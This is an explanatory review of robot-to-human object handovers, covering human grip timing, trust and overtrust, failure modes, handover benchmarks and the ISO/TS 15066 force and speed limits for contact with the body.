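# Safety and Trust When Robots Hand Objects to People and Work Beside Them

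## What happens when a robot hands something to a person?

A handover is a joint action in which a giver transfers an object to a receiver. When the giver is a robot, the person's hand comes close to a powered gripper, and for a moment both hold the object. Whether the handover goes well depends partly on engineering (how the arm approaches, how hard the gripper holds the object, and when it lets go) and partly on what the person expects the robot to do.

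Several kinds of robot can hand objects to people. A collaborative arm, or cobot, is a jointed arm on a bench or pedestal, designed to work near people without a fence. A mobile manipulator is an arm on a wheeled base, so it can fetch a tool from the other end of a building. A humanoid has a torso, a head, two arms and usually legs. An AI system that acts in the physical world through any of these bodies is called an embodied agent.

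For a long time only trained workers came near a robot arm, but in 2026 the person taking an object from a robot may be a trained machinist or a customer buying coffee. *The dynamic nature of trust* (Rhim, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) describes barista arms that make coffee and serve it to customers, and assistive arms that help patients with disabilities. These arms tend to be smaller and less dangerous than factory arms, but they can move in so many ways that an untrained person cannot fully anticipate them. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, December 2025), a review of 121 studies, describes humanoids as also moving out of controlled industrial sites into everyday life, while the adaptation of key safety standards lags behind the technology.

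### From request to release

*Object Handovers*, a review of the robotics literature by Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues (2020), provides the standard description of a handover. It divides the action into two phases. The pre-handover phase ends when the receiver first touches the object, and the physical exchange lasts from that contact until the giver fully releases the object. The two phases contain six steps, all of which occur when a robot hands a screwdriver to an assembly worker.

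A handover begins with a request or an offer. The worker may ask for a screwdriver, or the giver may hold out a tool first, as a chef holds out a spoon to ask a junior cook to stir. Either one can communicate this by speaking, glancing or reaching out an arm.

Next, the giver grasps the object, and has to plan for how the receiver will take it. People usually hold a screwdriver by the handle to drive a screw, but to pass it on they hold the metal rod and leave the handle free. They also change how they place their fingers. Kopnarski, Rudisch and Voelcker-Rehage (2023), in *A systematic review of handover actions in human dyads*, report an experiment with 34 people and 17 everyday objects in which participants chose a fingertip grip in 73.6% of trials that involved a partner, compared with 50.9% of trials in which they handled the object alone. A fingertip grip covers less of the surface,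 so the partner has more room.

During the approach, the giver carries the object to a place that both can reach. When both are people, this place is roughly halfway between them, and the receiver usually starts reaching while the giver's arm is still moving. Most of the robots that Ortenzi and colleagues surveyed instead moved to a fixed or pre-planned spot and left the person to adapt.

The shared hold begins when the receiver's fingers touch the object. The receiver's grip tightens as the giver's loosens, and the weight passes from one hand to the other until the giver lets go. If the giver lets go too late, the receiver has to tug. Most release controllers try to prevent premature release, where the robot drops the object by letting go before the person has a firm grasp.

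The handovers described so far are direct, from hand to hand. In an indirect handover, the giver puts the object down on a table or other surface and the receiver picks it up. This lets the receiver choose when and how to take hold, and the person and the robot never pull on the object at the same time. But the receiver has to move more, and an indirect handover is not much use to the mechanic under the car. Nearly all the robotics research concerns direct handovers.

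The direction of the handover also matters. In a human-to-robot handover, the robot has to close its gripper on the object without closing it on the person's fingers. Ortenzi and colleagues found more work on robot-to-human handovers than on the reverse, and more on the approach than on the physical exchange. The second imbalance is a little odd, since the exchange determines whether the object is dropped.

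### Half a second between two people

Much of what engineers know about the exchange comes from watching people hand objects to each other. *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers with Design Implications* (Khanna, Björkman and Smith, 2023) has the largest set of recordings among the works discussed here. Thirteen pairs stood across a table and passed a 3D-printed baton back and forth 8,672 times. Sensors inside the baton measured how hard each person squeezed and what forces passed between them. The study timed each handover from when the receiver's squeeze rose above 0.4 newtons (about the weight of 40 grams) to when the giver's fell below it.

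With the plain 0.8 kg baton, each pair's average exchange time was between about 400 and 580 milliseconds. Adding lead weights to bring the baton to 1.8 kg lengthened the exchange significantly in nine of the thirteen pairs, and asking the giver to shut their eyes did so in ten. Averaged over the pairs, the increases were modest, from roughly 480 milliseconds to 560 with the heavy baton and 580 with eyes closed. Half a second is a fair summary, and it agrees with the 300 to 500 milliseconds that Medina, Duvallet and colleagues (2016), in *A Human-Inspired Controller for Fluid Human-Robot Handovers*, collect from earlier experiments.

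Grip force is how hard the giver squeezes the object, and load force is how much of the object's weight and pull the giver carries. An object held between two fingertips slips once the load *L* exceeds 2*μG*, where *G* is the grip force of each fingertip and *μ* is the coefficient of friction. The giver therefore needs to squeeze with a force of at least *L*/(2*μ*) with each fingertip, and in practice adds a margin. As the receiver takes over the weight during the half-second handover, *L* falls and the giver can loosen its grip.

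People loosen their grip on an object as the receiver takes its weight. Medina and colleagues had three people exchange a sensor-equipped object 25 times, with one of them wearing a pressure-sensing glove, and found that the giver's grip force fell almost linearly with the giver's share of the load. Twenty-five trials alone would be thin evidence, but Ortenzi and colleagues report the same linear relation from an earlier experiment, except when either person carries very little of the load.

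Near the end of a handover, the giver keeps holding the object while carrying almost none of its weight. Costanzo, De Maria and Natale (2021), in *Handover Control for Human-Robot and Robot-Robot Collaboration*, take this lingering grip to mean that the giver is responsible for the object's safety. The grip could also linger because fingers are slow to open, but some other results favour caution as the explanation. Kopnarski and colleagues describe an experiment in which givers began to let go later when the meeting place varied at random or when the receiver wore a glove, conditions that made it harder to be sure of the receiver's hold.

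The giver keeps the object safe, but how quickly they release it depends partly on the receiver's speed. In *Humans adjust their grip force when passing an object* (2018), Controzzi, Singh and colleagues varied how fast the receiver reached out. Givers began to release at the moment of contact whatever the speed, but they released faster when the receiver reached faster. Kopnarski and colleagues conclude that during the approach, the giver is mainly responsible for timing and the receiver adjusts. Medina and colleagues also found the giver's arm leading and the receiver's following at that stage. Together, the findings suggest that the giver largely decides when and where the hands meet, and the receiver then influences how quickly the object changes hands.

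Human givers rely on sight to a surprising degree when timing their release. A giver who begins to open their hand at the moment of contact must have predicted the contact by watching the receiver's hand approach. When givers can't see, they release later, after the kind of delay needed to react to touch. Khanna and colleagues point out that a robot that relies on force alone is in much the same position as the givers in their study who had their eyes closed. Those givers made the receiver wait longer and pull harder.

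Several laboratories have found the half second and the linear grip, so robot designers can probably rely on them for healthy young adults passing simple objects. The evidence is weaker for other people and tasks. Kopnarski and colleagues screened 9,092 search results and kept ten studies, with 189 participants in total. Where the studies gave ages, nearly everyone was between 18 and 32. In half of the studies the experimenter played the receiver, so the studies largely left out the people whose behaviour matters most for the design of a robot giver. The 26 participants in the baton recordings were also young, aged 14 to 28, and 22 of them were male. A frail person taking a cup from a care robot may behave quite differently.

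### What a wrist sensor measures

A robot handing over an object often has to track the exchange through a force-torque sensor at its wrist. The sensor measures pushes along three axes (up and down, left and right, forward and back) and twists around the same axes. Because it sits between the arm and the gripper, these six measurements reflect any force or twist on the held object.

Suppose the robot is holding the 0.8 kg baton still. After the software subtracts the gripper's weight, the sensor reads about 7.8 newtons downward. A person takes hold and lifts with 3 newtons, and the reading drops to 4.8. The robot's share of the load is now 4.8/7.8, or about 62%. If the person pulls the baton towards herself, the sensor also registers a horizontal force, and if she knocks one end, it registers a twist. When the arm is moving, the reading also includes the force needed to speed up or slow down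 the object. Medina and colleagues therefore split the reading into a part that moves the object, a part that holds it up, and a remainder from the robot and the person pushing or pulling against each other.

The sensor in the robot's wrist cannot measure how hard the person is squeezing the object, which is what a careful giver would most like to know. The person's thumb and fingers press from opposite sides, so their forces cancel. Khanna and colleagues argue that a robot can instead treat the shift of load as a sign of a sufficient grasp, because in all thirteen of their pairs the receiver's grip was, on average, already stronger than the giver's by the time the load shifted. The inference is sensible, but the experimenters had told participants to hold a baton between their fingertips. Someone who supports a box from below on an open palm takes the whole load without gripping it.

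Khanna, Björkman and Smith conclude from the half-second average in *Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers* (2023) that a robot must decide on its release in a split second to hand things over as naturally as a person does.

### Trust, and where people put their hands

So far the receiver has been a pair of hands. She also has expectations, and these steer the hands.

After two decades of literature, researchers have not agreed on what trust in a robot is, according to Rhim and colleagues. Many use a definition from John Lee and Katrina See, who wrote about automation in general. *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020) reports that definition as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Alan Wagner and colleagues prefer to define trust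 as a belief that the trusted party will act to reduce a risk the truster has taken on. The difference is slight for handovers, because both definitions treat trust as a state of mind and require that the person have something to lose.

Reliance is what a person does because of trust. Suppose a robot barista arm hands a customer a full mug of hot coffee. She trusts the arm to hold on until she has the mug, so she relies on it by reaching out with one hand while reading her phone. If the arm lets go too early when a customer merely brushes the mug, her trust exceeds what the robot can do, which is called overtrust, and she may scald herself. Another customer, who has seen one spill, trusts the arm too little. He insists that it put every mug on the counter, even though it handles a firm two-handed grasp well. Trust calibration means matching a person's trust to the robot's actual reliability,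 so the first customer should trust the arm less and the second should trust it more. A café that tried to make everybody trust the arm more would worsen the first customer's overtrust.

Rezaei Khavas and colleagues link these errors to misuse, which follows from trusting a robot too much, and disuse, which follows from trusting it too little. Rhim and colleagues add that disuse tends to do less direct harm, though people then go without the help the robot could have given. This difference is one reason experimenters have tested more than one group of volunteers to see who follows an unreliable robot.

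It helps to distinguish trusting a robot from taking an object it offers, because people may take the object for other reasons. A patient whose only helper is an assistive arm may take a cup from it without trusting it much. Her doubts would show up in a questionnaire but not in video of her hands.

The hands are what get hurt in a handover, and trust affects how people use them. It affects whether the fingers close near the gripper or well away from it, whether a second hand comes up underneath, and whether the person is looking. Trust probably affects the forces as well. A confident receiver is likely to reach faster, and human givers release faster in response. A robot that cannot do the same will still be holding on when the person pulls. A wary receiver may touch the object, draw back and touch it again, producing forces at the robot's wrist that can closely resemble an accidental bump.

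## What counts as a safe handover?

A hesitant touch on a mug can trigger the robot's release before the receiver has a grip. Whether the falling mug hurts her depends on what is in it and where it lands, so a definition of a safe handover has to cover the object as well as the person. Ortenzi and colleagues put the person's physical safety first, and also count the safe transfer of the object and the safety of the robot itself. Leaving the robot's own safety aside, a handover is safe if it meets five conditions:

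1. The robot does not strike, clamp or trap the person hard enough to cause harm.
2. The robot presents the object so that the person can take it without touching a blade, a hot surface or some other hazard.
3. Neither side drops the object or spills its contents.
4. The robot does not drag the person along with the object.
5. If a step fails, the robot has a way out that does not make things worse.

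The first condition allows some contact. A gripper that brushes a palm does no damage. How much force is too much depends on which part of the body is touched and whether that part can move away.

The conditions can also conflict. A robot that holds on until the person clearly has a firm grasp will drop fewer objects, but people will have to tug harder to take them. A robot that grips harder is less likely to let a glass slip but more likely to crush a paper cup.

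The danger can last a little longer than the exchange. *A Multimodal Handover Failure Detection Dataset and Baselines* (Thoduka, Hochgeschwender and colleagues, 2024) points out that the receiver may need time to steady the object and get used to its weight or temperature. A handover is unsafe, for example, if someone takes a mug, finds it too hot and drops it a second later.

### Where handovers fail

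Thoduka and colleagues identify failures by asking how the person might not fulfil the aim of each phase. They focus on the person because a better-engineered grip cannot prevent someone from ignoring the robot. The table below combines their list with failures the robot can cause, most of which follow from the safety requirements in Ortenzi and colleagues' review. Withdrawal is the phase after the exchange, when the two hands separate.

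| Phase | Direction | What the person may do | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Robot to human | Not reach for the object | Hit the person; hold out a blade or a hot surface; spill the contents |
| Approach | Human to robot | Not offer the object; drop it on the way | Move its gripper towards the fingers |
| Physical exchange | Robot to human | Touch the object without grasping it; drop it | Let go too early; hold on while the person pulls |
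| Physical exchange | Human to robot | Let go before the gripper has closed | Close on the fingers; grip too weakly or crush the object |
| Withdrawal | Robot to human | Drop the object after taking it | Move away while still gripping |
| Withdrawal | Human to robot | Keep holding the object | Pull the person's hand along |

To help robots recognise the person's failures, Thoduka and colleagues recorded 589 handovers in both directions, with two robots and 17 students. Before each trial, the experimenters told the student whether to cooperate or to fail in a particular way, for example by ignoring the robot or refusing to let go. Of the trials, 156 succeeded. The experimenters chose that share, so it does not show how often people ignore robots or drop things in ordinary use.

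The team then trained models to classify the outcome of a handover. Video was an important input, and adding the forces at the robot's wrist and the gripper's position improved the results. Video and force data probably each capture something the other misses. A person who ignores the robot produces no force at its wrist, and a person who keeps hold of a bottle may look on camera much like one who is slow to let go.

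The main weakness of the recordings is that the failures are acted. The students knew robots well, and a patient who forgets what he was reaching for may move quite differently. The objects also posed little danger. Thoduka, Hochgeschwender and colleagues list 22 kinds in *Datasheet for the Handover Failure Detection Dataset*, including a banana, a towel and a jug, but no knife. *Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a more natural collection, in which the experimenters kept failures that happened without being staged, but it has only 72 recordings, from six people who each passed a cup to a robot and got it back twelve times.

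A robot that detects a failure must also respond sensibly. Thoduka and colleagues describe a system that aborts the handover if it detects a collision or if the person comes too close to the spot the robot is about to grasp. They also cite a finding that people expect a robot to explain why it failed and are not satisfied by gestures alone.

Freezing is not always safe. A gripper that freezes shut on a jar keeps the jar from falling, but one that freezes shut on a fingertip traps the person, and opening it may drop the jar. The robot therefore has to tell failures apart before choosing a response. Few research systems do this. Ortenzi and colleagues found that only a minority handled errors at all, and those mostly dealt with disturbances and falling objects.

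### Knives, hot cups and unknown objects

A robot that hands someone a knife blade first can cut them, even if it carries the knife smoothly and releases it at the right moment. Ortenzi and colleagues say that the robot should point the tip away from the receiver and offer the handle. They add that a blade thrust towards someone can look like a threat. When handing over a cup of hot coffee, the robot should leave the handle free and avoid spilling.

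These rules often require the robot to hold the part of an object that is harder to grip. *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (2025) explains that the robot should grasp a sharp object by the blade because a person wants the handle. A two-finger gripper then has to hold a thin, smooth piece of steel. To leave a mug's handle free, the gripper has to fit around the body. One common research gripper opens to 85 millimetres, so it cannot fit around a mug 90 millimetres wide and may be able to lift it only by the handle that the person needs.

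If the robot grips an object by the part the person needs to hold, the person has to turn it round. Ortenzi and colleagues report that receivers finish their next task sooner when the robot's grasp takes that task into account, because they don't have to readjust their hold. Readjusting a screwdriver only takes a moment, but the person could get cut each time they readjust a knife.

An unknown object is harder to hand over safely because its shape may not show that it is dangerous. *A Study of Human-Robot Handover through Human-Human Object Transfer* (2023) used two identical cups, one empty and one full, and treated the full one as hazardous because it could spill. An ordinary colour camera may not distinguish between them if the cups are opaque, and it cannot measure the contents' temperature. A cautious robot could treat every open container as full and hot until it has evidence otherwise.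 This would make it needlessly slow with empty cups, but that seems acceptable.

People take hold of even a familiar object in different ways. *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026) criticises existing methods for typically predicting a single arrangement of hand and object. A left-handed cook, or someone with a bandaged thumb, may reach for the part that the robot's gripper covers.

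The vast majority of the experiments that Ortenzi and colleagues reviewed avoided these difficulties by using a single class of object, most often something cylindrical such as a bottle.

### Intent-Handover

In *Intent-Handover*, Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues built a system that infers from speech which part of an object a person will need. The person can name an object, such as scissors, or describe a use, such as cutting paper.

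Software first turns the request into text. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, then identifies the right object on the table and fills in a template that assigns one part of the object to the robot and another to the person. For a request to drill a hole, the robot gets the head of the drill and the person gets the handle. A second model, trained on 400 recorded sequences of people grasping things, then predicts how the person's hand will hold the object.

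The robot next goes through a list of possible grasps. It rejects any grasp for which the object is too wide for the gripper, and any in which the gripper would approach the part that the person will use. Among the remaining grasps, it chooses the one with the lowest avoidance cost:

*A* = cos *θ* − *d*

Here *θ* is the angle between the direction the gripper approaches from and the direction the predicted hand points, and *d* is the distance between the centres of the gripper and the hand. When the gripper and hand point straight at each other from opposite sides of the object, cos *θ* is −1, its lowest value. A larger distance lowers the cost further.

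The formula allows some grasps close to the hand. If *d* is in metres, a grasp from the opposite side at 5 centimetres scores −1.05, while one at right angles to the hand at 20 centimetres scores −0.20. The robot prefers the lower score, so it chooses the closer grasp. The formula also sets no minimum clearance, so if every available grasp is close to the hand, the robot still picks one.

A camera tracks the person's shoulders, elbows and wrists during the delivery. The robot aims for a point in front of the torso that the person can reach with the elbow bent at about 90 degrees. With an upper arm of length *a* and a forearm of length *b*, that point is √(*a*² + *b*²) from the shoulder, or about 39 centimetres for lengths of 30 and 25 centimetres.

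Thirty people aged 22 to 35 tested the system with 16 everyday objects. Each person did five handovers with the full system and five with each of three reduced versions: one that ignored the part the person would use, one that ignored the clearance between gripper and hand, and one that ignored both. The order of the versions was random. After each set of five, participants filled in a questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 7. Zhang and colleagues report these averages, with a dash where they give no comparison:

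| Rating | Full system | Ignores the part used | Ignores clearance | Ignores both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust: competence | 5.8 | 5.0 | – | 4.6 |
| Trust: reliability | 5.6 | 5.3 | – | 4.7 |
| Trust: benevolence | 5.3 | 5.2 | – | 5.0 |
| Perceived safety | 6.1 | – | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Comfort | 5.6 | – | 5.4 | 4.8 |

When the robot ignored the part the person would use, participants thought it less competent and slightly less reliable, but no less well-meaning. When it ignored clearance, they felt much less safe. Both effects are plausible.

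The result for comfort is weaker. Zhang and colleagues expected people to feel less comfortable when the robot ignored clearance, but the fall from 5.6 to 5.4 was not statistically significant. Comfort fell clearly only when the robot ignored both clearance and the part used. The team concludes that a comfortable handover needs both constraints, but the table contains no comfort rating for the version that ignored only the part used. Ignoring the part used might by itself account for the whole drop. The missing rating also leaves open whether a badly presented object makes people feel less safe, which is the most important question for knives.

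The full system completed 110 of 150 handovers, or 73%. In 18 trials it misinterpreted the request, usually because several objects on the table fit the request. Most of the other 22 failed because there was no feasible path that the system could find for the arm with the chosen grasp. The published results do not include how often the gripper touched a hand, so the evidence for safety is how safe people felt.

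### How researchers measure safety

Ortenzi and colleagues report that the most popular measure is success rate, the number of successful handovers divided by the number of attempts. On its own, success rate doesn't distinguish a failure in which the robot stands still from one in which it pinches a finger.

Some experiments count these cases separately. *Object-Independent Human-to-Robot Handovers using Real Time Robotic Vision* (2020) sorts 520 attempts into successes, failed grasps, failures to detect the object within 30 seconds, and safety stops, in which an observer halted the robot because it might not act safely. However, the system's four developers handed over the objects themselves, and each offered every object ten times in a row, which gave them time to learn what worked. *Learning human-to-robot handovers through 3D scene reconstruction* (2025) also reports both a safety rate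 and a success rate.

A handover may also succeed largely because the person turns a wrist or catches a slipping object. *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2026) blindfolded participants to limit how much they could make up for the robot's errors. Each trial ended when the robot let go, whether or not the person still had hold of the object. This test is harsher, and fairer for a robot that will serve people who are looking elsewhere.

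Success rates also come from too few trials to rule out rare injuries. If a laboratory runs 150 handovers and nobody gets hurt, the true injury rate could still be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a café robot serving 300 cups a day would injure six customers daily on average.

Interaction force measures how hard the person and the robot pull against each other, so it shows when the robot holds on too long. But a low force doesn't mean the handover was safe, because a robot that drops the mug before the person pulls also produces a very low force. Force at the wrist is also a poor guide to cuts, since a blade can break the skin at a force that would be harmless from a blunt handle.

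Physiological measures such as heart rate, skin conductance, muscle activity and pupil size can pick up anxiety or strain without relying on what people say. They do not measure danger, though, because a harmless but sudden movement may startle someone, and a person who overtrusts a dangerous robot may stay calm. Ortenzi and colleagues leave these measures out of their recommended minimum because they require sensors on the person's body.

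That minimum set of measures consists of the success rate, the duration of the handover, the time the receiver needs for the next task, and questionnaires about fluency, trust and whether the person and robot share goals. Using it would make experiments easier to compare, but it is a weak test of safety because none of the measures directly records collisions, spills or near misses.

Questionnaires measure how safe people feel, and a robot that rarely touches people can still score badly. *R2HandoverSim* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2026) compared four handover methods in simulation and then in 600 real handovers with 30 people. One method, Contact-Handover, had the lowest rate of contact with the simulated hand, 3.6%, but participants gave it the lowest average score for perceived safety, 2.4 out of 5. With real, noisy sensors, its gripper sometimes covered the part of the object that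 the person wanted to hold, which led to awkward repositioning or made the object slip.

The low contact rate may understate how often the robot would touch the hand, because the simulation checks each trial for several faults in order, records only the first, and checks for hand contact last. With objects such as tools, which people need to hold in a particular way, it recorded hand contact in 12.6% of trials for the simplest of the four methods. But nearly half of that method's trials had already failed for other reasons. Among those that reached the contact check, the rate was about 24%.

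Zhang and colleagues argue that detailed measures, such as how often the gripper blocks the part the person needs, predict people's ratings better than the success rate alone. Their results only partly support this. Intent-Handover had the lowest blocking rate in simulation and the best ratings, but Contact-Handover had the second-lowest blocking rate and the worst ratings for comfort and safety.

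The benchmark is also not an independent check on Intent-Handover, since the same team built both. Both papers report that the system succeeded in 73.3% of 150 handovers with 30 people, so they may describe the same trials. However, their average times differ. *Intent-Handover* reports 11.30 seconds for its trials with people, while the benchmark paper reports 11.30 seconds for simulation and 14.62 seconds for real handovers.

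### The CORSMAL measure

CORSMAL, a research project on handing containers to robots, produced a measure that scores the person's safety and the object's safety separately. *Towards safe human-to-robot handovers of unknown containers* (Pang, Xompero and colleagues, 2021) uses 112 video recordings of people handling eight cups and glasses, either empty or partly filled with pasta, rice or water. The recordings stop before the handover, and a simulator completes it, so a bad grasp cannot hurt anyone.

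The human safety score is meant to be the probability that the robot grasps the container without touching the hand. It depends only on *l*, the shortest distance between the robot and the hand:

*ψ*ₕ = 1 / (1 + exp[(2*l*/*L* − 1) · ln((1 − *c*)/*c*)])

*L* is a safety distance of 2.1 centimetres, which the team derived from the widths of a human finger and a gripper finger, and *c* is 0.995. The score is 99.5% at 2.1 centimetres, 50% at half that distance, about 6% at half a centimetre, and 0.5% at contact.

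The object safety score is meant to be the probability that the robot will not drop, break or deform the container. It compares *F̃*, the grip force that the robot plans to use, with *F̂*, the force that the container's true weight requires:

*ψ*_f = (1 − *c*)^(|*F̃* − *F̂*| / *F̂*)

The planned force is proportional to the robot's estimate of the weight. If a full glass weighs 200 grams and the robot estimates 180, the force is 10% too low and the score is about 59%. An estimate of 100 grams gives a score of about 7%. Overestimates lower the score in the same way, because too much force can crush the container.

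Both scores are useful for comparing systems, but neither is a probability in the ordinary sense, because Pang and colleagues chose the curves rather than fitting them to records of real collisions or breakages. The human score leaves out speed, so a gripper that moves slowly to within a centimetre of a finger scores the same as one that moves there quickly. The object score applies the same penalty to a steel mug as to a plastic cup. Neither score includes the temperature of the contents.

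The object score can also change drastically once the robot grips the object. In one test with a half-full container of pasta, the score was 95% for the planned force and 0.25% for the force the simulated gripper actually applied.

Of the 112 simulated handovers, only 12 ended with a good grasp and an accurate delivery. In 35 others, the robot did not try to take the container because it could not do so safely, as can happen when a person's hand covers too much of a glass. A success rate would count all 35 as failures, even though the robot kept the person's fingers safe by not trying.

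### When the robot should not hand it over

A robot can also deliver an object indirectly, most simply by putting it on a table. In *Hand Over or Place On The Table?*, Phan and Cosgun (2025) compared this with direct handover when people were busy. Fifteen participants aged 18 to 24, mainly university students, played a typing game while a mobile robot brought them a plush toy. Each experienced both methods, in varying order, and a nearby label showed which to expect.

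| Rating out of 7 | Direct handover | Placed on table |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 4.53 | 6.67 |
| Perceived safety | 4.60 | 6.67 |
| Intuitiveness | 4.40 | 6.40 |
| Confidence in the robot | 5.60 | 6.40 |
| Mental demand | 3.80 | 3.53 |

All the differences except in mental demand were statistically significant, and all 15 participants preferred the table. Typing performance fell by 12 to 19% with the direct handover. Phan and Cosgun advise robots to use the table when a person is occupied and to keep direct handovers for people who are free to take part. A robot that can only hand things over directly should wait until the person is free.

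The preference is clear, but the sample is small, and the task favours the table because players lose points in the typing game whenever they are interrupted. A plush toy also cannot hurt anyone, so the experiment measured perceived rather than actual safety. With a hot drink, either method could be the more dangerous one. A person who reaches for a mug without looking may scald herself, but a mug the robot leaves beside a typist's elbow may spill later.

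The case for declining a direct handover is strongest when the robot cannot meet one of the basic conditions for safety. If the robot can grip a hot mug only by the handle, the person would have to take the hot side. Placing the mug on a table lets the robot release the handle before the person picks it up. The same applies to a knife held by the handle. A table also helps when the robot's camera has lost sight of the person's hand.

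Some people cannot take an object from a table, such as a patient who cannot reach the bedside cabinet. A robot handing such a person a cup has to get her attention and wait until she is ready. *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* (2025) explores combining small movements, visual signals and speech to do this. If she does not respond, the robot should keep hold of the cup and move it out of her way.

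## How hard may a robot touch a person?

A robot that moves a cup out of a patient's way may bump her arm. Power and force limiting makes such a bump tolerable by capping the robot's force, pressure and speed. The caps usually come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. It divides the body into regions and gives force and pressure limits for each.

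The speed limit has to apply before the robot touches anyone. Early designs detected a collision from the arm's motor currents and then stopped the arm, but *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) explains that this reaction comes too late to reduce the first spike of force much. The designer therefore needs to know how fast the arm can be allowed to move when it makes contact.

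### Contact as a spring

ISO/TS 15066 treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses are the robot and the body part, and the spring is the person's flesh. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the speed limit from this model using the following quantities:

- *F* is the largest force the body part may bear, in newtons.
- *k* is the stiffness of the body part, in newtons per metre. A stiffer part pushes back harder when something dents it by the same amount.
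- *m*ᵣ is the effective mass of the robot, meaning how heavy it is at the point of contact. ISO/TS 15066 takes half the mass of the moving parts and adds the payload.
- *m*ₕ is the effective mass of the body part. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg but counts as 2 kg, because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it.
- *μ* is the reduced mass, which combines the two masses: 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ₕ + 1/*m*ᵣ.
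- *v* is the speed of the robot relative to the person just before contact.

Suppose the arm hits a hand at rest. The arm slows down, the hand speeds up, and the flesh compresses until both move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is *m*ᵣ*v*/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ). The arm and hand together now have ½*μv*² less kinetic energy than the arm had on arrival, and the compressed flesh stores the difference.

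A spring that pushes back with force *F* stores an energy of *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the permitted speed:

*E* = *F*²/2*k* = ½*μv*², so *v* = *F*/√(*kμ*)

The force peaks at this moment, so whether the arm and hand then bounce apart doesn't affect the peak. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) describes how ISO/TS 15066 assumes that they don't bounce. Zanella and colleagues show that the same formula follows without that assumption.

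### A hand and a chest

The table is for a robot with an effective mass of 11 kg, such as an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg payload. It uses the body values from ISO/TS 15066, as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the same forces and stiffness for the back of the hand.

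| | Hand and fingers | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit for clamping | 140 N | 140 N |
| Force limit for a blow | 280 N | 280 N |
| Stiffness *k* | 75,000 N/m | 25,000 N/m |
| Effective mass *m*ₕ | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Reduced mass *μ* | 0.569 kg | 8.63 kg |
| Permitted speed for a blow | 1.36 m/s | 0.60 m/s |

For the hand, the calculation is 280/√(75,000 × 0.569), or 1.36 metres per second. For the chest, it is 280/√(25,000 × 8.63), or 0.60.

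The robot may hit a hand more than twice as fast as a chest, even though the force limits are the same. The hand is light, so the blow knocks it out of the way and only about 5% of the robot arm's kinetic energy goes into compressing the flesh. The chest is much heavier and hardly moves, so about 78% does. This difference outweighs the chest's greater softness, which on its own would permit a speed 1.7 times as high as for the hand.

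Making a robot lighter raises its speed limit more for some body parts than for others. Halving the effective mass to 5.5 kg raises the limit for the chest by about a third, to 0.81 m/s, but the limit for a free hand by less than 3%.

The rule for estimating the robot's mass is rough. Zanella and colleagues point out that the effective mass changes with the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. In postures where the effective mass is higher than the estimate, the formula lets the robot move too fast.

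### Why clamping has a lower limit

ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes transient contact, a brief blow from which the body part can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps the body part against something. Because flesh tolerates a short load better than a lasting one, the force limit for a blow is twice the limit for clamping, except on the skull, forehead and face.

Clamping is also worse because the body part cannot move away. If a robot presses a hand against a table, the hand behaves as though it had infinite mass, so the reduced mass is the robot's full 11 kg and all the arm's kinetic energy goes into the flesh. With the clamping limit of 140 N, the permitted speed is 0.15 m/s for the hand and 0.27 m/s for the chest. The hand now requires the lower speed because its low mass no longer helps and it is still three times as stiff as the chest.

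Zanella and colleagues argue that the specification underestimates the danger of clamping. It lowers the force limit for clamping but still uses the effective mass of a body part that can recoil, which would permit a speed of 0.68 m/s for the hand. In the spring model, a hand trapped against a table and struck at that speed would experience a force of about 616 N, more than four times the limit. The actual force could be even higher, because the model leaves out the motors, which may keep pushing.

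The two kinds of contact can also be hard to tell apart. Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment*, found that the specification defines the two kinds by whether the body part can recoil, but applies the force limits to phases of the contact. A trapped hand first receives a short spike of force and then a lasting squeeze. One assessor might compare the spike with a limit of 280 N and another with a limit of 140 N, so the first would let the robot move twice as fast.

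A robot that cannot tell which body part it might hit has to keep to the limit for the face, which is only 65 N and is no higher for a blow than for clamping. Zanella and colleagues calculated what this means for the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm. If the arm might hit a face and clamp it, it may move at only about 0.10 m/s, which means taking five seconds to carry a cup half a metre. If it could rule out hitting anything but a hand that was free to recoil, the average limit would be 2.2 m/s. Manufacturers therefore have a strong incentive to let robots use cameras to identify what they might hit, but a robot that mistook a face for a hand would be moving far too fast.

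### Where the limits come from

The 140 N in the examples came from existing injury data, not from an experiment designed for robots. IFA, the occupational safety institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, searched publications and databases for such data to set the first limits, as it describes in *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) call the limits for blunt contact preliminary because they rest on these data, in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*.

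The specification's pressure limits for clamping have a firmer basis. Researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body, using an algometer, a device that presses a small plunger against the skin and measures the force. The plunger had a square aluminium face, 14 millimetres across, with rounded edges. The pressure increased until the participant began to feel slight pain.

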